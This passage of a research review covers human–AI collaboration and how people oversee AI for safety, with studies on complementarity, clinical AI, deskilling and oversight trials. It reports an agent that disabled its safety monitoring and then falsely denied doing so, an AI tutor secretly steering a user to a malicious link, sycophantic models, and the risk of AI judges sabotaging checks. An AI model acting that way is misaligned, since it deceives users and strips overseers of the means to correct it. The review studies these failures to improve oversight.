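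A group can get stuck even if everyone plays sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has one orange neighbour and one purple one. Neither can avoid a clash by switching, so both stay green. If one of them switches to orange anyway, there is no immediate improvement, but the clash moves to the orange neighbour, who may be able to end it by turning green or purple.

In some networks, the researchers replaced three people with bots that made a decision every 1.5 seconds. The bots normally chose whichever colour reduced clashes with their neighbours, but in some groups they picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time, which is on average once every 15 or 5 seconds per bot. The researchers also varied whether they placed the bots where they had many neighbours, where they had few, or at random.

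Without bots, 20 of 30 groups solved the problem, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots with 10% randomness held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups solved it, and the median time fell to 103 seconds. With the other eight combinations of randomness and position, results did not differ clearly from those of groups without bots.

In central positions, bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Their neighbours also became less willing to try odd colours. Bots with 30% randomness broke up those deadlocks but created new clashes and made the whole network less stable. Only the bots with 10% randomness reduced both problems, partly because well-connected people near them experimented more while people at the edges became steadier.

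Only one of the nine comparisons was significant, which calls for some caution. If no bots had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about one time in eight. But an overall test across all the groups also found a difference, and a follow-up with 340 more people produced similar solution times. Those people knew they were playing with bots, so disclosure did not remove the benefit as it had in the prisoner's dilemma. Players in this game had nothing to gain by exploiting a bot.

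The 10% bots differed from the sensible ones in the same positions only in their randomness, so in this experiment the imperfect moves themselves caused the improvement. They were imperfect only from a local point of view. The researchers also tried fixing three central positions at colours taken from a known solution, and those groups did about as well as groups with the 10% bots. Randomness made up for the bots' lack of information about the wider network, and a bot with more information would not have needed it. Randomness also needs careful design. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, found in simulations that the benefit depends on where in the decision process the randomness enters and on the make-up of the group.

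Bots can also help groups without making odd moves. In Shirado and Christakis's *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), bots influenced who interacted with whom, and cooperation in a game about shared contributions rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. By contrast, Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2025 experiment by Dell'Acqua and others in which an automated co-worker reduced teams' performance, trust and effort even when it outperformed the human workers. That experiment does not show that a weaker machine would have done less damage.

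### Partners that people like

People's opinions of their partners predicted results poorly in these games. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more likeable and trustworthy than human partners, yet they cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with people. An agent's perceived intelligence significantly predicted cooperation with it, but its perceived trustworthiness did not. In the colouring game, people became less satisfied with their neighbours as the bots became more random, even at the level of randomness that helped the group most. In Hanabi, people strongly preferred the rule-based partner, although their scores with the two partners did not clearly differ.

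Small mistakes can make a machine more likeable. In *To Err Is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people interact with a humanoid robot that either behaved flawlessly or made errors, including both technical errors and breaches of social convention. People liked the faulty robot better and did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. These ratings show how likeable people found the robot, but a person working with it would still have to deal with its errors.

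Developers can also train a model directly to be likeable, but this can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training Language Models to be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, retrained five language models to give warmer answers. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. The warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The researchers tested the models' answers rather than people's decisions, so people working with the models could have done better or worse than the error rates suggest. But a user who judged the models by how pleasant they were would have preferred the less accurate ones.

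## Pooled studies and records from real workplaces

A single experiment tests a few AIs on one task with one group of people. To find out how well people and AI usually work together, researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. They average the results and look for differences between the experiments that might explain why the results vary. Hospitals offer another kind of evidence, because doctors there may use an AI for months, long enough for their skills to change.

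### The average result of working together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. Those 74 were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results. They converted each result into standard deviations so they could average results measured on different scales.

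People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better alone, but 0.46 better than the person when the person was better alone.

One of the pooled papers shows this pattern on two tasks that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. They identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

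Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Pairs did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.27, when they chose between fixed options. They did better, by 0.19, when they created content such as text or images, though that gain taken by itself could be due to chance.

### Why this does not favour a weaker AI

These results do not establish that people should work with an AI weaker than themselves. The meta-analysis compares different studies, with different tasks and people, so it cannot show how the same people would have done on the same task with a less accurate AI.

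Pairs are compared with their better member working alone, and that standard also rises with the AI's accuracy. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time reaches 84% with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and 87% with one that is right 90% of the time. The pair with the more accurate AI makes more correct decisions, but it falls three points short of its better member, while the other pair beats its better member by four.

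The pooled results follow this pattern. Pairs gained 0.74 over the person alone when the AI was the better partner and 0.46 when the person was. This difference is also not good evidence that a stronger AI helps more, because the AI tended to be better on tasks that people did badly, where they had more room to improve.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular workplace, because about 98% of the variation between results was not due to sampling error. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments also used systems that sort cases into categories, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cautions that the results may not apply to current language models.

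### Newer pooled results

The shortfall has since reappeared in studies of generative AI, which includes language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

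Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and the shortfall was 0.20 when eight unusual ones were excluded. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The automated method could also have introduced errors, although a second AI checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes.

People again gained more from AI when it was better than they were. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The general shortfall has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for example, people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

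Experiments may underestimate what human–AI pairs can achieve because they give people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session and were never told the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

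Pairs with feedback beat the better partner by 0.12, while those without it fell 0.17 short, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with pairs 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and no study had varied only the feedback.

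Medical reviews reach similar conclusions from weaker evidence. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI often improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they made a judgement first.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of language models. Only two contributed to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy, which was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. Pooling is also difficult because researchers measure different things. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) reviewed 140 studies and found inconsistent definitions of effectiveness among them.

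### Two definitions of complementarity

Researchers who agree on how to measure accuracy can still disagree about whether a person and an AI have achieved complementarity. Suppose each gets two of three cases right, and the person settles every disagreement correctly.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Case 2 | Right | Right | Right |
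| Case 3 | Wrong | Right | Right |

The usual definition of complementarity compares totals over the whole set of cases. The pair gets three right and each partner alone gets two, so the pair achieves complementarity.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, instead compares the final decision in each case with the better of the two original answers. Count a wrong answer as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0. The two measures are then

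gain over the whole set = lower of the partners' average errors − pair's average error = 1/3 − 0 = 1/3

gain case by case = average of the lower error in each case − pair's average error = 0 − 0 = 0

By the second measure, the pair has gained nothing, because one partner already had the right answer in every case. Ferrario proves that choosing between existing answers can never produce complementarity in this sense. The final answer is always one of the originals, so it cannot be better than the best of them. The result holds for any number of people and AIs, however good they are at choosing.

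Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use the usual definition and reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a pair that changes its answer only when the partners disagree achieves complementarity if, for each partner, it corrects more errors than it introduces. Both theorems are correct and differ only in their definition of a gain.

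The case-by-case definition does allow complementarity when the final answer can differ from both the person's and the AI's original answers. For example, if a person's estimate is too high and an AI's is too low, their average can be closer to the truth than either. Averaging does not help in the same way with probabilities for a yes-or-no question. If the person gives the true answer 70% and the AI gives it 80%, the average of 75% is worse than the AI's figure. But if both started from even odds and used independent evidence, combining that evidence would give about 90%, better than either.

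Ferrario argues that the stricter definition suits medicine and safety monitoring, where a good average can hide a failure to use the best answer in an important case. The definition is useful for counting such failures, but it compares the pair with an imaginary judge who always knows whether to believe the person or the AI. An organisation deciding whether to use a person, an AI or both needs to compare how each option performs over the whole set of cases.

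### What went wrong in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues also counted how clinicians responded to AI advice in seven studies. The clinicians first made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those counts, show how often clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right and how often they gave up a right diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

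| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
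| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

Clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone in the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, but in none of the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

The counts suggest instead that clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies followed the AI's advice too little. They rarely gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and lost much more by keeping their own wrong answers when the AI was right. As in the lie-detection trial, they saw the advice only after giving their own answer, so these studies can't show whether a good AI makes people examine a case less carefully.

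None of the seven pairs meets the stricter definition of complementarity. In the spinal X-ray study, the clinician, the AI or both were initially right in 95% of decisions, but the final decision was right in only 88%. This was still much better than the 79% clinicians achieved alone.

### Automation that does more of the work

Researchers studied how people take over from automated systems in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and others compared systems that did different amounts of a task, from only highlighting information to choosing an action and carrying it out.

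More automation generally improved performance while the system worked (average correlation +0.51) but made people worse at taking over when it failed (−0.34). People also tended to lose track of the situation. The harm was most likely once a system chose actions as well as analysing information.

How much a system does is different from how often it is right. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) varied the first and kept the second the same in a simulation of air traffic control. Each of 204 students used one of two systems. The simpler system highlighted aircraft that might come too close together, and the student had to judge the danger and act. The other prevented the conflicts itself. Both systems handled the same 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the other six.

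Students with the simpler system resolved the missed conflicts faster. That system was no less reliable, so its advantage probably came from keeping students involved in the task. People who must take over from an AI may therefore benefit from doing more of the work themselves, even if a more automated system would be just as accurate.

Unexpectedly, students missed fewer conflicts after periods when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. They missed more when they were tired or had a heavier workload.

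Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems behave in ways that simpler ones do not, and that researchers should look for design principles in observations of real work.

### Radiologists who discounted good advice

In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and others, hundreds of professional radiologists assessed cases with or without an AI's predictions. According to Wharton, the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average.

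The radiologists changed their assessments in response to the AI, but they gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often using the same information. Suppose a radiologist and the AI each estimate an 80% chance of disease from the same X-ray. If neither has any other evidence, the chance is still 80%. A radiologist who started from even odds and treated the two estimates as independent would raise it to 94%.

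Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes help more if developers trained it on information the radiologist lacks. That would support using a less accurate AI, but the benefit would come from the new information, so an AI that only read the same X-ray less well would not provide it.

Radiologists can also follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which they read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right, but between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. More experienced radiologists followed fewer of the wrong suggestions, but they still followed many. So doctors may give good advice too little weight on average and still miss many of an AI's errors.

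### Skills after months with an AI

An AI adviser might also weaken people's ability to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

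Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), although the data are compatible with a true drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

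The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so other changes could have caused the drop. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors who used the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than the rate without AI in the first period. This could mean that the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or that something unrelated to skill had changed.

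Even if the AI caused the drop, the study cannot show whether doctors lost skill or just paid less attention after getting used to the AI's help. It also did not compare AIs of different accuracy. A stronger test would assign some centres to use AI and others to work without it, then have every doctor examine patients without AI.

A later experiment shows more clearly that AI can interfere with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. Because assignment was random, AI is much more likely to be the cause here than in the colonoscopy study. But the programmers who used AI learned less about a new tool, whereas the endoscopists may have lost a skill they already had,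 and a short experiment cannot show how long either effect would last.

### What a doctor adds to a much stronger AI

In most of these medical studies, the AI and the doctors were about equally accurate. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a much larger gap between the company's system and generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

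These figures compare AI and doctors working separately, but they show how difficult it would be for a doctor to improve on the AI's diagnoses. In 1,000 of the very hard cases, the AI gets 170 wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the doctor would be right in about 61 of those 170 cases and wrong in about 531 of the 830 that the AI gets right.

If the doctor could always tell which of them was right, the pair would get 89.1% of cases right. A doctor who corrected the AI in all 61 cases would still have to change no more than 60 of its 830 correct answers to wrong ones, or about 7%, to do better than the AI alone. In the seven clinical studies, the final decision was wrong in 5% to 20% of the cases that the AI got right. Those studies involved different tasks, but their results suggest that a doctor with the final say could easily make the AI's results worse.

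A doctor's independent diagnosis could be useful even if the doctor did not have the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of error. An AI could use a doctor's disagreement as a reason to order another test. This benefit would shrink if the AI became so accurate that it left very few errors for a doctor to catch.

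The comparison also covers only part of a doctor's work. In a simulation, a patient's answers and test results are available on request, but in practice a doctor may have to examine a frightened patient or notice that the record is wrong. The doctors were also generalists, and a hospital would often send these cases to specialists.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that even when the AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Counts of correct diagnoses weigh every error equally, so they don't show whether doctors prevent such errors.

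## Trials in which people check the work of AI systems for safety

People who check AI systems for safety mainly work to prevent rare but serious errors. Developers train language models partly on human judgements. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Human judgements also help developers filter training data, test models and watch for harmful behaviour after release. AI systems now do part of this work, but people still write the rules and check how well the systems apply them. If people approve behaviour that only looks good, training will reward it, so their mistakes can spread.

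When people check an AI's work for safety, their correction rate matters more than their average accuracy. A developer who already has the AI's verdict learns little from a person who repeats it. The person improves on the verdict only by being right when the AI is wrong, and average accuracy can hide a drop in how often that happens. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right offsets a nine-point fall in their correction rate, so their average accuracy stays the same.

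### A trial on eight oversight tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published results on 3,957 items from eight datasets, the largest such collection they know of. Some items asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an AI agent doing routine office work was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others asked people to check facts, solve puzzles or choose the better of two replies to a user. The researchers recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers took their most common answer as the group's.

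In one condition, people worked alone. In another, they saw the three answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated most likely, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and the model's confidence was hidden, which made it harder for people to pick its top answer. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it produced with high confidence. People answered the rest, edited what they disagreed with and reviewed the final answer.

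People working alone were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items only the people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

These figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They considered more than forty datasets and kept only those on which a test model scored below 70%, so that people had something to add. For example, they dropped a test of finding hidden back doors in computer code because the AI was right 95.8% of the time. The results therefore describe oversight tasks that are hard for AI, and people may have much less to contribute to easier ones.

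### Fewer corrections at about the same accuracy

Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much, but both greatly reduced how often people corrected the AI. The table compares people's answers with those of the model that helped them. The figures for accuracy when the AI is right are calculated from the shares that Shi and colleagues report.

| Condition | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI is right | Correction rate |
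|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| With three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| With smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Compared with people working alone, people who saw Sonnet's answers gave about 220 fewer right answers where Sonnet was wrong, and about 190 fewer wrong answers where Sonnet was right. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the group that saw Sonnet's answers was less accurate than Sonnet by itself.

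Some of the AI's errors were false alarms, so a lower correction rate does not always mean that people missed more harm. In one set of reports about share trading, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive, and people working alone judged all 31 correctly. The robot plans give a more direct measure of missed harm. People working alone missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, while people who saw Sonnet's answers missed 18.8% and people who had Gemini's questions missed 15.1%. People with help were better at approving safe plans, so a score that counts wrongly rejected safe plans and missed unsafe plans equally would hide most of the increase in missed harm.

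Showing people several answers did little to help them notice when the model's top answer was wrong. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer shown was right, people who picked one of the answers shown chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its reasons may have persuaded them, as explanations did in other experiments.

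In one conversation, an assistant told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When asked about this, the assistant said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this reply deceptive. Sonnet favoured the answer that it was truthful, and two of the three people who saw Sonnet's answers agreed. Their screens also showed the correct answer, that the reply was deceptive because the assistant had earlier implied the user was male.

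Gemini's smaller questions left people little to do. On the questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the answers itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People were supposed to handle the uncertain parts, but they mostly reviewed Gemini's answers.

### How secure the finding is

The comparison between conditions is observational, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and their records do not show random assignment. Some groups were also very small. All the unassisted judgements about robot plans came from just 11 people, so a few unusually careful people could explain part of the apparent drop in detection. The general pattern is more credible, because it appeared with both kinds of help and fits randomised experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong.

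The datasets' official answers are also sometimes wrong. The researchers required them to be at least 90% accurate, so there could be many cases where the AI was right and the official answer was wrong. In one case, people seemed to have followed a mistaken warning about an agent, but the researchers read the transcript and found that the agent had sent out data it should not have. Some of the lost "corrections" may therefore be cases where people were right to follow the AI.

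The October trial extends *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May 2026, in which people adopted most of an AI's suggestions, including 61% of its wrong ones. Even so, their correction rate was 24.6% with suggestions and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI had low confidence on the questions used, and people working alone had corrected so few of its errors that their correction rate had less room to fall.

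The May trial also shows that dividing a task into smaller questions can leave out the one that matters. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model meant to help people judge the conversation split the task into ten questions about gardening, the tutor's apparent subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this kind of help, every final answer on the 17 deception items was wrong. For the October trial, the researchers had the model explain how each smaller question served the overall purpose, and this failure did not recur.

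A fact-checking trial suggests that the way AI help is presented can keep the correction rate from falling. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain and others asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, collected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. For 280 sentences that the checker was unsure about, different groups of people saw different parts of its work.

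When the checker's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so this help did not make them worse at correcting the checker's mistakes. People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. The checker was equally accurate in every group, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference.

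### Letting a program choose between the person and the AI

If people and AI fail on different items, a program could collect both answers and choose between them, which is called routing. The program, like a person who overrides an AI's advice, does better than the AI alone only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, so it needs some indication of which answer is more likely to be right.

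Shi and colleagues tried several signals for deciding whether to use the person's answer or the AI's, including how confident the model was and whether it gave the same answer five times in a row. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, this method scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. A few rules helped slightly. One rule compared Sonnet's answers with those of the unassisted people and used whichever set was more consistent. It was right on 67.9% of the test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Choosing correctly between the two every time would have scored 79.1%.

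The rules failed most often on the tasks closest to safety. When Sonnet approved unsafe robot tasks, it often gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule counted this consistency as certainty and rejected 39 correct human answers. One rule for choosing between Gemini and people always picked Gemini, so it missed all 418 items that only people got right. Three of the methods missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections on deceptive and unsafe behaviour, compared with at most 4% on the other tasks.

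Seeing Sonnet's suggestions made people more accurate on average, but it did not improve the program's combined answers. The program already used Sonnet's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so people's greater accuracy where Sonnet was right added little. People who had seen the suggestions also corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors. When Sonnet was wrong, the combined answer was 7.2 points less accurate with them than with people who had worked alone. A developer who judged the help by people's average accuracy would overlook this loss.

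Routing also gained little in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where the best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than people, and people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

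*Human-AI Complementarity* reports a fact-checking trial in which the AI checker's confidence helped identify sentences that people judged more accurately. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure about. On those 280, the majority view of people working alone was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, and giving people the quotations raised it to 91.3%.

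These gains may be slightly overstated. The researchers chose the cutoff for low confidence using the same sentences they measured the result on, and some people in the 91.3% group had practised in earlier rounds. With practice, people working without help improved from 75.1% accuracy on the whole set at the start to 82.7% in a later round. In that later round, routing still beat the AI alone, but the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. On the sentences the checker was unsure about, seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate than working alone.

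### Whether a less accurate assistant would have helped

None of these trials randomly assigned people to assistants of different accuracy. They show that people correct fewer errors with some kinds of help than with none, but not that people would have corrected more with a less accurate assistant. Comparing Sonnet's help with Gemini's cannot show whether they would have, because each model gave a different kind of help.

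Two results from the October trial hint that weaker assistance would have been worse. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness, where the models were far more accurate than people. On the fact-finding questions, people who saw Sonnet's answers did 26.3 points worse than people working alone. Sonnet could search the web when it scored well on these questions by itself, but not when it helped people, so its suggestions were probably much less accurate. If so, people were not wary enough to ignore them. But Shi and colleagues do not report how often the suggestions were right, and people may not have known that Sonnet could not search.

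The same researchers conclude that "a less accurate judge can be a more complementary partner". The less accurate judges here were people, so this is not evidence that a weaker AI can be better. On seven of the eight datasets, people working alone corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. People's errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did (a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60). People helped because they made different errors from Sonnet, and a judge who made the same kinds of error as people, but less often, would have helped more.

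An earlier paper, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people without it. This shows that an unreliable assistant can be useful, but not that a more reliable one would have helped less.

The missing experiment would give everyone the same oversight task and randomly assign them to work with an assistant of 70%, 85% or 95% accuracy, for example, or with no assistant. Once people had got used to their assistants, the assistants would all make the same errors, as in the third experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach. The researchers would count approvals of harmful behaviour separately from false alarms.

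Sharing the errors would keep the experiment to a practical size. Detecting a fall in the correction rate from 37% to 27% takes about 340 judgements of wrong verdicts per group, or more if each person makes several of them. If researchers waited for natural errors, the group with the 70%-accurate assistant would have to judge about 1,100 items to encounter that many, and the group with the 95%-accurate assistant nearly 7,000.

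### A hybrid judge and the case for AI oversight

Rishub Jain led or co-led all three trials. He is also a co-founder of Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to combine human and AI judgement for oversight. Its founders have a stake in finding that people can contribute, so their reports of failure are more convincing than their optimism about future methods.

The launch announcement, *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, describes an initial $11 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, including $7 million for the first year. In its first six months, Sampura plans to build better "judges", which can be people, AIs or combinations of the two. A judge assesses whether an AI behaved correctly and in line with human intentions in a conversation or a longer task. Sampura will rank judges on a public leaderboard, then study how AI companies could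 use the best ones in training, testing and monitoring. It may try them with independent evaluators first.

One reader of the announcement asked how Sampura would avoid optimising its judges for a score that fails to capture what people want, which is the problem the judges are meant to solve. The same reader doubted that the work would favour safety, since better judges would also help companies make AI more capable.

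AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* reports another criticism. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, thinks the industry relies too heavily on general benchmarks. She wants tests suited to particular uses, just as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness and dose. The October trial gives her view some support. Shi and colleagues used patterns from the May trial to write instructions for routing questions to people or AI, but the resulting program did no better than the AI alone on the new tasks.

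Others would rather use AI to oversee AI. An AI judge can read far more than people at lower cost, and it is already more accurate on many tasks. According to Sampura's announcement, most research on oversight uses language models in place of human judges, partly because they are cheaper and faster and partly because many researchers expect people's role to shrink. The trials strengthen this case. In October, a developer who used Sonnet's answer every time would have done about as well as one who paid for thousands of human judgements and a program to choose between them. If people with an AI assistant mostly repeat its errors, their approval also gives less assurance than it seems to.

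There is a case for keeping people as judges even if they are no more accurate on average than AI judges, because AI judges may share blind spots with the systems they check. The higher correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's is consistent with this. *Human-AI Complementarity* adds that a sufficiently capable AI judge might itself sabotage the checks, so developers should not fully trust it without human supervision. People can protect against these problems only if their judgements stay independent of the AI's, but in the October trial, people who used an AI's help made errors more like that AI's.

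## Design options for AI that people must be able to check

Most of the AI systems in these experiments made frequent, ordinary mistakes. The recruiters' two imperfect AIs were wrong about 15% and 25% of the time, and Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the items in the October oversight trial. Safety researchers worry more about rare, very harmful failures that the system may conceal.

In a small example that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent doing a routine programming task removed a program's link to safety monitoring, then falsely told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI suggests that this could be benign over-persistence, but does not yet have a satisfying explanation. A user who relied on the agent's own report would not have known that anything needed correcting.

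Joint accuracy, the main measure in the experiments, is also a poor guide to how well people check an AI whose failures are rare. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10 of 10,000 tasks. A reviewer who notices 60% of the harmful acts but wrongly objects to 10% of the harmless tasks would catch six harmful acts and raise 999 false alarms. That reviewer would be right about 90% of the time, while someone who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time but catch no harmful acts.

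The experiments are also limited because participants could usually see what they needed to judge the AI's answer. Their results are therefore better evidence of how carefully people look than of what they would find if a system had left a misleading record. The table compares seven ways of keeping people able to check an AI and gives the main weakness of each when a failure is concealed.

| Option | Keeps the AI's full accuracy? | Evidence from people | Weakness against concealed failures |
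|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering accuracy on purpose | No | Weak and mixed | Ordinary mistakes may draw attention to the wrong things |
| Planting known errors | Yes | Good for visual search | Helps mainly with failures like the planted ones |
| Paying for or auditing checks | Yes | Little effect on accuracy in one trial | A random audit will probably miss a rare failure |
| Sending people only doubtful cases | Yes | Small gains in fact-checking | A concealed failure may look like a clear case |
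| Asking for the person's judgement first | Yes | Mixed | The person must be able to judge the case unaided |
| Training for handoffs and legibility | Sometimes | Very little | A clear account can be false |
| Making weaknesses predictable | Mostly | Good in a simple game | People may stop looking where the AI is strong |

### Making the AI less accurate on purpose

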